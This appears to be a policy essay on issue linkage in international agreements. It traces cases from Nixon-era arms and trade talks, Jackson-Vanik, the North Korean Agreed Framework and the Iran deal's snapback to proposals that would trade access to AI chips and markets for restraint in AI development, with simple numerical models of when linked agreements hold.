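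In May 1972 the Soviets had to decide whether to link arms control to the Vietnam War themselves. Two weeks before he was due in Moscow for a summit, Nixon ordered the mining of Haiphong, the North Vietnamese port where Soviet ships unloaded supplies. The Soviet leaders received him anyway and signed a treaty limiting missile defences and an interim agreement on offensive missiles. One reading is that linkage worked, because Moscow wanted arms limits and trade enough to tolerate an attack on its ally's harbour. But the Soviet Union went on supplying North Vietnam, which suggests that it kept the two issues separate.

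A narrower link within the arms talks worked better. According to *Nixon and Arms Control*, Nixon and Kissinger insisted on tying limits on defences to limits on offensive missiles. The planned American defence system was, at least on paper, much more ambitious than the Soviet one, so the Soviet Union had a reason to want limits on defences, while the United States wanted to slow the growth of the Soviet missile force. Each side got the limit it cared about more and could verify the other's compliance by satellite.

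### A trade agreement with one condition too many

Trade was also a major part of détente, the relaxation of tension between the United States and the Soviet Union. The Senate Finance Committee's *Background Materials Relating to the United States-Soviet Union Commercial Agreements* (1974) describes six commercial agreements from 1972 and 1973. In the trade agreement of October 1972, the United States promised most-favoured-nation treatment, meaning the tariffs it charged its ordinary trading partners. In return, the Soviet Union agreed to pay $722 million for American supplies from the Second World War. If the United States did not grant the lower tariffs, the Soviet Union would automatically be released from paying all but $48 million of that sum.

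The Soviet Union could get most Western goods without buying from the United States. In 1971 it imported $4.3 billion worth of goods from non-communist countries, including $162 million from the United States. The United States mattered mainly as a source of grain and of long-term credit to develop Siberian gas. The grain agreement of July 1972 committed the Soviet Union to buy at least $750 million worth over three years, and it bought about $700 million worth in July and August alone. By the time the two governments signed the trade agreement in October, the Soviets had already secured most of the grain, so credit was the main thing Washington could still withhold.

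Congress had to approve the tariff cut, and it used that power to press the Soviet Union on emigration. In 1972 the Soviet government had imposed a "diploma tax" on educated people who wanted to emigrate, many of them Jews. According to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Jews In Former Soviet Union*, the tax was among the reasons Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik proposed an amendment to the trade bill. The amendment denied normal tariffs and government credits to communist countries that restricted emigration. Nixon and Kissinger had meant trade to reward Soviet restraint on arms and in regional conflicts. The amendment made that reward depend on emigration as well, which the 1972 agreement did not mention.

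Kissinger spent much of 1974 negotiating with Jackson. Under their informal agreement that October, the president could waive the amendment for an 18-month trial period, based on assurances about emigration that Kissinger said he had received from Moscow. Jackson announced a benchmark of 60,000 exit visas a year. He also said that President Gerald Ford would halt the lower tariffs if he felt that the Soviets were not acting in good faith, according to *State Department Says Kissinger Stands by His Letter to Jackson*, a report by the Jewish news agency JTA. So the American president would judge any breach, by a standard that the Soviet Union had not accepted. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, rejected this account of the assurances in a letter that Kissinger received on 26 October and kept from Congress.

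The Soviet news agency published Gromyko's letter on 18 December, while Kissinger was having breakfast with Dobrynin. Dobrynin's *Record of a Conversation with US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger* (1974) gives Moscow's objections. He called the emigration condition interference in Soviet internal affairs. He also complained that a separate bill capped American credits at $300 million over four years, which he called "next to nothing". The Soviet leaders had been hoping for up to $40 billion, according to the encyclopedia entry *Jackson-Vanik Agreement*, so the cap allowed them less than 1% of that. By Dobrynin's account, Kissinger learned of the cap only when he telephoned his deputy, and then shouted at him. Dobrynin was writing for his superiors and had reason to show himself winning the argument, but the gap between the credits hoped for and those allowed explains much of the refusal.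 The Soviet leaders were being asked to concede more for less credit, and because the emigration benchmark was public, meeting it would look like surrender.

Ford signed the trade act on 3 January 1975, and on 14 January Kissinger announced that the Soviet Union would not bring the 1972 trade agreement into force. Moscow also stopped paying its wartime debt. Jackson treated the refusal as a Soviet breach of good faith and opposed any softening of the law, according to JTA's *Jackson Reaffirms Justification for Linking U.S.-Soviet Trade with Russian Emigration Practices*. Jewish emigration fell from about 35,000 in 1973 to about 13,000 in 1975. The collapse of the trade agreement can't explain the whole decline, which began before the amendment became law, but the link had not increased emigration.

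The arms talks continued. Ford and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had agreed on the outline of a second strategic arms treaty, SALT II, in November 1974, and the two countries signed it in 1979. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December, President Jimmy Carter cut grain sales to the Soviet Union and asked the Senate to postpone ratification. The Soviet Union bought much of the missing grain from Argentina. Yet both sides kept roughly to SALT II's limits until 1986, probably because each feared the other's missiles more than it wanted to build its own. Yungblyud and Ilyin (2023), who study the American debates on trade law, argue that détente's economic foundation was too weak to prevent the confrontation of the early 1980s, though the arms limits held for several years without that foundation.

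Defenders of the amendment look at a longer period. According to the encyclopedia entry, Jewish emigration rose sharply whenever Moscow wanted trade benefits, in 1978–79 and again in 1989–91, when it reached 213,042 in a single year. The first increase is decent evidence that the Soviet government responded to the condition. The second came while Mikhail Gorbachev was loosening controls generally, so trade can explain only part of it.

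By then the condition was largely met, but the penalty remained. Russia received normal tariffs in 1992 under a trade agreement that Congress had approved the year before. The amendment still applied to Russia, so for about two decades those tariffs depended on presidents regularly finding that Russians were free to emigrate. In 2002 a quarrel over American chicken exports helped delay repeal. Congress stopped applying the amendment to Russia in December 2012, after Russia had joined the WTO and American exporters stood to lose from further delay. The same law imposed new sanctions on Russian officials over human rights. A government deciding whether to comply with such a condition has to consider that legislators may find other uses for the penalty after it complies.

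### Reactors and fuel oil for a plutonium freeze

In the early 1990s North Korea had a small reactor at Yongbyon, a plant for extracting plutonium from its spent fuel, and two larger reactors under construction. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found signs that the country had extracted more plutonium than it admitted. After a crisis in which the United States considered bombing the site, the two governments signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October 1994.

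North Korea froze all of these facilities and let inspectors stay to monitor them. It also agreed to store some 8,000 spent fuel rods without extracting their plutonium. In return, the United States promised 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year and agreed to organise the construction of two modern reactors less suited to making bomb material, with a target date of 2003. North Korea would dismantle its old facilities only when the new reactors were finished, and it had to satisfy the inspectors about its past nuclear activities before it received the key nuclear parts. Each step was supposed to give the other side a reason to take the next one.

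The United States had promised North Korea the reactors, but South Korea was to pay about 70% of their cost and Japan most of the rest. Both had their own disputes with North Korea. When a North Korean submarine ran aground on the South Korean coast in 1996, South Korea held up the project until Pyongyang expressed regret. When North Korea fired a rocket over Japan in 1998, Japan suspended its contribution for about two months. The US Congress disliked paying for the oil, so shipments often came late. Workers poured the first concrete for the reactors only in August 2002, and nobody expected them to run before about 2008.

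Delay weakens a linked reward even if nobody cancels it. Suppose a promised reactor is worth 100 to North Korea on the day it starts, and North Korea's yearly discount factor is 0.9. The reactor is worth 90 today if it is one year away but 53 if it is six years away, while the gain from restarting the old plant stays the same.

The Framework survived one false alarm. American intelligence suspected that North Korea was hiding a nuclear plant under a mountain at Kumchang-ri. In 1999, after the United States pledged more food aid, North Korea let an American team inspect the site, and the team found empty tunnels.

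The agreement ended over a new suspicion that North Korea had a secret programme to enrich uranium, another route to a bomb. In October 2002 American diplomats told North Korea that they knew of the programme. They reported that North Korean officials had admitted it, which North Korea later denied. The Framework froze plutonium plants and committed North Korea to carrying out a separate promise not to enrich uranium, but it provided no way to settle the accusation, and the inspectors at Yongbyon could not settle it either. In November the consortium building the reactors stopped the oil shipments. In December North Korea restarted its plutonium programme and expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It extracted the plutonium from the stored rods, enough for perhaps six to eight bombs, and tested a bomb in 2006.

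The accusation was right in substance, since in 2010 North Korea showed a visiting American scientist an enrichment plant. But in 2002 uranium was the less immediate danger. By stopping the oil, the United States and its allies punished a suspected uranium breach but lost a plutonium freeze that inspectors had confirmed for eight years. They had more to lose from ending the deal than North Korea did. Defenders reply that paying a cheating government would have encouraged it to cheat again, and that Congress would have refused the money anyway. A partial penalty, such as slowing the reactor work while continuing the oil, might have answered both points, although nobody can know whether North Korea would have accepted it.

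### What the Iran deal gave each side to lose

The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, which Iran reached with six powers and the European Union in July 2015, linked nuclear limits to relief from sanctions. Iran agreed to keep at most 300 kg of uranium gas, enriched to no more than 3.67%. Power stations use uranium enriched to about that level, while bombs need about 90%. Iran also removed about two thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and shipped most of its stockpile to Russia. In return, the UN and the EU lifted most of their nuclear sanctions, and the United States stopped penalising foreign firms that bought Iranian oil. IAEA inspectors judged Iran's compliance and repeatedly reported that it was meeting the terms, apart from small overruns on heavy water, a material used in some reactors.

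Iran had a great deal to lose from a breach, but the United States did not, because it had kept most of its ban on its own firms' trade with Iran. The biggest American commercial interest was probably Boeing's agreement to sell Iran 80 aircraft. When Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018, he objected mainly to its expiry dates and to what it left out, such as missiles and Iran's support for armed groups. The only incentive the United States had to stay in the deal was to keep Iran from resuming its nuclear work, and Trump judged that sanctions would do that.

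The European governments tried to keep Iran in the nuclear deal by trading with it themselves. In 2019 they set up a payment company that avoided the dollar, but it completed only one transaction, for medical goods, before they closed it in 2023. European firms valued the American market far more than the Iranian one, and their governments could not order them to trade with Iran. Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in early 2018 to under 0.5 million by late 2019.

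Iran waited a year and then broke the limits one at a time.

| Date | Limit that Iran crossed |
|---|---|
| July 2019 | Stockpile of 300 kg, then enrichment to 3.67% (it went to about 4.5%) |
| September 2019 | Research on advanced centrifuges |
| November 2019 | No enrichment at the underground plant at Fordow |
| January 2020 | Number of centrifuges in use |
| January 2021 | Enrichment to 20% |
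| February 2021 | Extra inspections |
| April 2021 | Enrichment to 60% |

Iran described the early steps as reversible and promised to undo them if the economic benefits returned. This resembles a proportionate response more than the theory's grim trigger. It kept the Europeans hoping, and no single step was large enough to make them end the deal. But Iran's engineers would keep what they learned from running advanced centrifuges, so each step made a return to the deal less useful to the West.

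### Snapback, or making the penalty automatic

The negotiators of the 2015 deal foresaw that Russia or China could block new UN sanctions on Iran, which need nine of the Security Council's fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. The resolution endorsing the deal therefore included a clause known as snapback. Any participant in the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance" by Iran, and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to continue the relief. Russia and China could not stop the sanctions from returning if another permanent member vetoed continued relief.

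Suppose, for illustration, that Iran gains 3 by cheating and loses 5 under UN sanctions. If it thinks the Council has a one-in-five chance of overcoming a veto, the expected penalty is only 1, so it gains by cheating. If the clause makes sanctions certain, the penalty is 5, which exceeds the gain and satisfies the incentive constraint. The clause also makes it harder for the injured side to relent after a breach, because a government that prefers to forgive has to persuade the other permanent members.

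But suppose the United States has already imposed sanctions that cost Iran 4 of those 5. Snapback can then add only 1, so Iran has little reason to fear it. That was roughly the situation after 2018. The United States tried to trigger the clause in 2020, but almost all the other Council members said it could not because it had left the deal. Britain, France and Germany could use the clause but held back for years, since doing so would have ended what remained of the agreement.

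The clause that let the three European governments restore UN sanctions on Iran was due to expire in October 2025. They lost little by waiting while they could still act later, but in the last months they had to use the threat or lose it. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites that June. The IAEA estimated that Iran had held about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60% just before the attacks. The European governments offered to extend the deadline if Iran resumed talks with Washington, met its inspection obligations and dealt with that stockpile, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that Iran had made good and workable proposals of its own.

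The Europeans triggered the clause on 28 August. On 19 September the Council voted on a resolution to continue the relief. Four members supported it, nine opposed it and two abstained, according to the Jewish Virtual Library. The resolution fell five votes short, so no veto was needed. Before the vote, Russia had objected that the Europeans had no legal grounds and were violators themselves, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also failed a week later. On 27 September, at 8 p.m. in New York, six resolutions from 2006 to 2010 came back into effect. They include an arms embargo, travel bans, financial restrictions and a ban on nuclear and missile-related activity, according to Sinaiee's *UN sanctions on Iran officially reinstated* (2025).

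The snapback clause restored UN sanctions on Iran as designed, but Iran made no concession. The sanctions returned automatically in law, but each government still had to enforce them, and Russia and China called their return invalid. The clause allowed no partial penalty, and it let the accuser decide that a breach had occurred. Once Britain, France and Germany had used it, they had nothing further to threaten at the UN. Iran responded by suspending a new inspection arrangement with the IAEA, which made it easier to hide nuclear work, the conduct the sanctions were meant to punish.

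### Iran since the sanctions returned

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Iran then struck ships in the Strait of Hormuz to block oil and gas exports from the Gulf, and in April the United States began a naval blockade of Iranian ports, according to Reuters' *US Treasury says its moves to isolate Iran's economy are working* (2026).

In June the two governments reached an interim agreement. Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium, and the United States would waive its sanctions without ending them permanently, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). Iran would dilute the uranium on its own soil under IAEA supervision, and the two sides would have 60 days to reach a final settlement, according to Today.Az's *US-Iran interim accord links nuclear curbs to economic revival* (2026). Iran's concession would be harder to reverse,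 because a US president can withdraw a waiver in a day, whereas Iran would need far longer to enrich diluted uranium again, especially with damaged plants.

The agreement collapsed within weeks. According to Enikos' *Ιράν* (2026), a report on a Greek news site, Araghchi has since said that fighting resumed 15 days after the ceasefire and asked what the point would be of a deal that the other side broke two months later.

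Iran and the United States disagree about the order of steps. Under Iran's plan, the blockade would end and the strait would reopen first, and then Iran would receive a waiver for its oil sales and new sanctions would be cancelled. Nuclear talks would begin only after Iran had verified all of this, according to The Business Times' *Iran says contacts over ending war continue* (2026). Trump rejected the plan in September. In early November Iran sent a nuclear proposal through Qatar, but a senior Iranian official said Iran was not satisfied with "paper commitments" and wanted practical American steps first, according to The Business Times' *US, Iran edge closer to deal*. In early December the US Treasury promised more sanctions and Trump put off any decision until January, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Delays Iran Decision to January*.

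No agreement currently limits Iran's enrichment, and outsiders know little about what it has done with its uranium since the war began. The main obstacle to a new agreement resembles the one that ended the Agreed Framework. Each government doubts that the other will keep its side of the deal after getting what it was promised, and neither trusts anyone to verify compliance.

### Measuring linkage in alliance talks

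Three bargains chosen for their fame can't show how often linkage works. Poast (2012), in *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, noted that apart from a few case studies, nobody had direct, systematic evidence that linkage helps governments reach agreement. He studied negotiations over military alliances between 1860 and 1945, some of which included an offer of trade concessions. For example, a government might offer lower tariffs to a neighbour it wanted as an ally.

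Poast's main contribution was to include failed negotiations. Treaty databases contain only successful ones, so he combined a database with his own list of alliance talks that broke down. He then used matching to compare negotiations that were similar in other measured respects but differed in whether anyone offered a trade deal. Offers of trade raised the probability of agreement by about 36 percentage points.

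He gives five reasons why such effects are hard to measure:

- Many talks involve more than two governments, and a researcher who splits them into pairs counts one negotiation several times. He used the whole group as his unit.
- Someone has to decide what counts as linkage, and he counted provisions for trade cooperation.
- Failed talks leave no treaty behind, so the researcher has to find them in diplomatic histories.
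- If governments would have kept an agreement anyway, their compliance says nothing about linkage, so a test of enforcement needs cases with a strong temptation to cheat.
- Records often don't show whether anyone made a linked offer.

The fourth problem led Poast to study buffer states, which lie between two rivals that are at war or recently were. Their allies are often tempted to abandon them because defending them is dangerous. *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?* (Poast 2013) therefore treats their alliances as a "hard case", and finds that trade provisions made these alliances more credible. This is closer to evidence of enforcement linkage than the first result, which concerns only whether governments sign.

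Matching can account only for differences that the researcher has measured. Governments may offer trade mostly to partners they already expect to win over, in which case part of the 36 points reflects good relations. The sample is also limited to prospective allies, which had a common enemy and usually traded with each other already, so they had something to withdraw. The United States and North Korea had neither a common enemy nor existing trade.

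### Whether linkage overloads the talks

Sceptics argue that adding issues mostly gives more people a chance to block a deal. The political scientist James Morrow added in 1992 that, in a crisis, offering to give way on a second issue may suggest that a side badly needs a settlement, which encourages the other side to hold out for more.

The American record with the Soviet Union supports the sceptics in part. The emigration condition drew in Congress and the Jewish organisations that campaigned for it, and their demands caused the trade agreement to fail. The arms talks, which the two governments had largely separated from trade by 1975, produced another treaty. The present negotiations with Iran are the most overloaded, combining a war, a blockade, a shipping lane and sanctions with the uranium stockpile. Araghchi insists that enrichment can't be considered separately from Iran's other demands.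 But the war makes a settlement harder whatever is on the agenda, and Iran is unlikely to give up its uranium without getting something in return.

The narrow 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had the opposite weakness. Negotiators left out missiles and regional conflicts, which made an agreement possible, but critics in Washington later cited these omissions as a reason to withdraw. Including them might have satisfied some of those critics, but it might also have prevented any agreement.

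Who adds the extra issue may explain the disagreement between Poast's results and the sceptics. In the alliance talks he studied, governments offered trade because they wanted the alliance, and the other side could decide what the offer was worth. Jackson added emigration over the objections of both negotiating governments. In 2024, China alone decided to make nuclear talks depend on arms sales to Taiwan. An issue that only one side wants to include is a further demand, and the other side needs something in return. In 1975, that would have meant far more credit than Congress was willing to allow.

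## Access to chips, markets and technology in return for restraint in AI

Training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, and very few companies can make them. According to *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), the United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. Nvidia, an American company, designs the most sought-after chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the advanced ones, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. The United States can therefore withhold compute (the chips and data centres used to train and run AI systems) much as it withheld fuel oil from North Korea and oil markets from Iran.

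The United States has repeatedly used its control over advanced AI chips as a bargaining tool since October 2022, when it first restricted their sale to China. It has hardly ever asked another government for restraint in AI in return.

### What the United States has asked for in return for chips

The most elaborate scheme was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, days before it left office. The rule sorted countries into three groups, as Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) explains. Close allies could buy chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo could not buy advanced chips. Each of the remaining countries could import the equivalent of 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips between 2025 and 2027, or twice as many if its government signed an agreement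 with the United States. Data centre companies could exceed the caps if they met strict security standards, reported on their operations and, if they were American, kept most of their advanced chips at home.

These were security conditions, meant to stop smugglers from passing chips to China and thieves from copying the weights of the largest models (the numbers that encode what a model has learned). The rule limited where companies could train the largest models, but not how capable or dangerous those models could be.

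In May 2025, Donald Trump's administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, which was due to take effect two days later. The Carnegie article had warned against replacing the rule with a separate deal for each country, because the State and Commerce departments had too few people to negotiate dozens of deals. A single deal between Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 had taken months. The article also warned that Washington might accept too little in return, for example by trading advanced chips for larger foreign purchases of American soybeans. It did favour bargaining hard with the Gulf states to get them to stop investing in China's AI and chip industries.

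The Trump administration chose to make separate deals with individual countries. In May 2025 it agreed with the United Arab Emirates on a very large data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. The UAE promised to finance American data centres at least as large as its own and to bring its security rules closer to American ones. That November the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips each to the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi state company Humain, subject to security and reporting requirements. The announced conditions covered investment and chip security, but not the safety of the models the buyers would train on the chips.

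The United States has allowed chip sales to China partly in return for money. In April 2025 it stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip that the company had weakened to comply with earlier limits. It let the sales resume in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. In December Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the more powerful H200 in return for a 25% share. The licensing rules that followed added security conditions, limiting the number of chips and requiring checks on the buyers.

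### Chips against rare earths

China can also withhold goods. It produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, a metal used in semiconductors, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in retaliation for wider American chip controls. In April 2025, after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, it restricted exports of seven rare earths, which manufacturers need for strong magnets.

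The two governments then began bargaining over their trade restrictions. The United States blocked sales of chip-design software to China and lifted the block in July 2025, after China agreed to speed up licences for rare earths. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that month that allowing sales of the H20 chip to China again had been part of the deal on magnets. In September the United States extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. China widened its rare-earth controls in October, and Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff.

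Trump and Xi Jinping called off the newest measures when they met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. The United States also cut its fentanyl-related tariff to 10%, which lowered average tariffs on Chinese goods from 57% to 47%, according to Fortune (2025). China then suspended its minerals ban for a year. The terms covered money, minerals, drugs and access to technology, but not AI safety.

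Unlike a threat over chips alone, the exchange gave each side a way to punish the other.

Neither government has kept strictly to the truce. By November 2026 China was on track to buy the soybeans it had promised for the year but had delivered only a fraction of the other farm purchases, and its rare-earth shipments remained far below their earlier level, according to HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit*. On 16 November the United States announced new limits on Chinese companies' use of chips in other countries. China's Commerce Ministry said the limits violated understandings between the two leaders, and it threatened countermeasures, but eight days later it extended the suspension of its minerals ban to 27 January 2027. Like the Lausanne students who often let a partner's defection pass, both governments have left apparent breaches unpunished to protect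 what they still gain from the arrangement.

The tariff part of the truce expires on 10 January 2027. On 25 November 2026, the United States announced plans for a new 20% tariff on Chinese goods, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), and China reserved the right to respond.

### An AI dialogue on the same list as tariffs

AI safety became part of these talks in September 2026, when American and Chinese officials discussed AI during their regular trade consultations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Xi visited Washington a few days later. The two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

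China and the United States both announced the dialogue alongside unrelated business. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists it seventh of eight items. The fifth covers tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods and an extension of the truce, and the eighth is a pair of pandas for Atlanta's zoo. The American version, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), adds a Chinese promise to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in each of the next two years.

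Neither list makes one item a condition of another. If the United States raised its tariffs, nothing in the text would entitle China to close the incident channel, and a government that hid an AI accident would not lose its tariff cuts. On AI, the two sides have promised only to talk and to set up the channel, so they have not yet agreed to any restraint that a link could enforce.

Trump and Xi came closer to a promise of restraint in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to Frudd's *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks contains this ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's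 term for AI). Bessent also treated the understanding as separate from the technology race, where he said, "We must stay ahead."

Trump and Xi left chips out of the bargain. China's account of the Shenzhen meeting does not mention them, and Trump suggested in an interview that the United States might sell China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Under such a policy, China's access to a chip would depend on the chip's age rather than on China's conduct. Export controls give China no incentive to behave well if Washington will not loosen them in return and has already made them as tight as it wants.

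### Access to the European market

The European Union makes access to its market depend on AI safety. Its AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require the company to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the European market or recall it.

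This gives the Commission strong leverage over companies that earn a lot in Europe, but it isn't a link between agreements, because the duty and the penalty concern the same product and no foreign government has promised anything. Like the carbon border levy, the AI Act applies to what companies sell in Europe, so a company that trains a dangerous model and uses it only in its own laboratories outside Europe would probably lose nothing.

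The table sorts the main arrangements by what governments asked for.

| Arrangement | Access on offer | Main conditions | What the conditions concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 (never enforced) | More chips for middle-group countries | Secure data centres, reports, most chips kept in the United States | Security |
| Gulf deals, 2025 | Large numbers of new chips | Investment in the United States, protection of the chips | Money and security |
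| H20 and H200 sales to China, 2025–26 | Older or weaker chips | Share of revenue, checks on buyers | Money and security |
| Busan truce, October 2025 | Lower tariffs, paused controls | Rare earths, action on fentanyl | Minerals, money and drugs |
| EU AI Act, enforceable from August 2026 | Sale of AI models in Europe | Tests, risk reduction, incident reports | AI safety |

### Proposals that make restraint the price

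O'Keefe, a lawyer who formerly worked at OpenAI, proposed "Chips for Peace", a package modelled loosely on the nuclear non-proliferation system. The name recalls Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology. Members would regulate their most advanced AI to common standards, share its benefits and keep dangerous systems from non-members. The agreement would not cover models without dangerous capabilities.

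Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a different penalty in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international organisation would certify countries whose rules for AI companies met its standards, much as aviation authorities check each other's safety oversight. Certified countries would refuse to import goods made with AI in uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips.

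The strictest proposal is a draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, published in November 2025 as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban training runs above a limit lower than the computing power used to train the leading models of 2023.

| Proposal | Obligation | Reward | Penalty | Verification |
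|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace | Regulate advanced AI at home to common standards | Access to chips and models, shared benefits | Expulsion and loss of advanced hardware and software | Inspections, reviews by other members, intelligence, monitoring of large cloud customers |
| Certification of countries | Meet international standards for oversight of AI companies | Export markets and supplies for AI | Import bans and possibly chip bans | Checks by the international organisation |
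| Draft treaty on training | Keep training runs below a fixed limit | Other members' restraint, continued use of existing AI | Loss of chips, and stronger measures against dangerous projects | Monitoring of the data centres that hold most AI chips |

All three would penalise outsiders as well as members that break the rules, so they combine participation linkage with enforcement linkage. As with a climate club, the threat works best once most chip makers and buyers have joined.

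Certification would put far more trade at stake than a ban on chips alone. But customs officers can't tell by inspecting a chair whether the factory used AI to design it. The same problem stopped governments from banning goods that were made with CFCs but didn't contain them.

O'Keefe lists benefits that members could share, including cheap use of advanced models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training and cash. He warns that a recipient might leave the agreement and keep the chips or model weights it had already received. An American company can cut off a foreign ministry's access to a model on the company's servers within a day, but it can't take back a copy of the weights that the ministry already has.

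### What a linked AI agreement would need

Suppose, using invented numbers, that two governments each gain 5 a year from mutual restraint in AI and 10 a year from trade that includes chips. A government that breaks the AI agreement gains 60 once, perhaps through a lead in military or commercial technology, and one that cheats on trade gains 20 once. If the discount factor δ is 0.9, a loss repeated every year from the next year on counts as 0.9/0.1 = 9 times its yearly value.

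| Case | Gain from cheating | Later loss | Does the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI restraint alone | 60 | 9 × 5 = 45 | No |
| Trade alone | 20 | 9 × 10 = 90 | Yes |
| Both linked | 80 | 9 × 15 = 135 | Yes |
| Both linked, trade worth only 3 a year | 80 | 9 × 8 = 72 | No |
| Both linked, 50% chance that a breach ends the other side's power to punish | 80 | 135 × 0.5 = 67.5 | No |

Trade has a slack of 70, which more than covers AI's shortfall of 15. But the link fails if the buyer learns to make its own chips and trade is then worth only 3 a year. Trade alone would still hold, with a later loss of 27 against a gain of 20, so the link would put a sound trade agreement at risk. The fourth row assumes that the gain from cheating on trade is still 20. If that gain shrank in proportion, to 6, the linked agreement would just hold, with a later loss of 72 against a gain of 66.

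AI differs from pollution because a breach may change which side can punish. A country that secretly built a much stronger AI system might use it to design its own chips or to disable the other side's networks. If q is the chance that a breach ends the other side's power to punish, the expected loss is 135 × (1 − q), which falls below 80 when q is more than about 41%.

Impatience would also break the link. At δ = 0.8, later losses add up to only 4 times one period's loss, and the linked penalty falls to 60. The real δ may be low, because the present understandings depend heavily on Trump and Xi personally. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I" were in charge, and he has about two years left in office, as NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* points out.

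### Chips that the seller can't take back

Cutting off chip sales punishes a breach more slowly than restoring a tariff does, because chips already delivered keep working. Suppose the yearly loss from a cut-off grows by 2 a year as those chips wear out or fall behind, until it reaches the full 10 in the fifth year. The present value of the loss is then about 74 instead of 90. The linked agreement still holds, because a breach would lose 119 in total and gain 80, but it now fails if a breach has more than a 33% chance of ending the other side's power to punish.

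Access to chips in other countries is easier to withdraw. The American rule of November 2026 requires a licence when a supplier knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies from China and other restricted countries more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The owner of a foreign data centre can also need American permission if it later starts renting these companies more than that amount of computing power from chips already installed, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

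That is a legal power rather than a technical means of shutting the chips off, and it works because the owner wants to keep buying American chips. O'Keefe also mentions devices built into chips that could block certain uses, though he calls the idea speculative and doubts it would hold up well against a determined government.

Rented computing time would therefore be a better reward than shipped chips. China already uses a good deal of it, and the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. The new rule restricts this access but sets no conditions that China could meet to regain it. Washington could offer licences for rented capacity in return for restraint, and withdraw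 them after a breach. China might refuse to depend on machines that a rival could shut off, and its companies would be handing their data to foreign operators.

### A reward that feeds the risk

Chips also differ from most rewards because a country can use them for the work it has promised to limit. Supplying them therefore increases the temptation to cheat. If each year of sales raised the gain from an AI breach by 10, that gain would reach 120 after six years. A government that cheated on both agreements would then gain 140 and lose only 135. If both governments expected this, each would have a reason to cheat earlier.

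One answer is to reward restraint with something else. Tariff cuts on toys, fish and medical devices, like those on the September list, would not help anyone train a model. But they are worth much less to a government that wants advanced AI, and a $30 billion arrangement is small compared with the trade between the two countries. The United States could also sell older chips, as it does now. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former adviser at the Commerce Department, describes that approach in AI Frontiers as keeping chips a generation behind, and would rather have the United States limit China's total computing power. A total limit would suit a restraint agreement better, since many older chips can together train a large model.

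Refusing to sell also weakens linkage. A buyer with no foreign supply puts more money into making its own chips, and once it succeeds, the seller has no supply to withdraw. Beijing has at times preferred independence even when it could buy. In August 2025, a month after the United States allowed sales of the H20 again, Chinese regulators urged companies to avoid the chip. O'Keefe concedes that a successful Chinese chip industry would seriously weaken his scheme unless China were a member.

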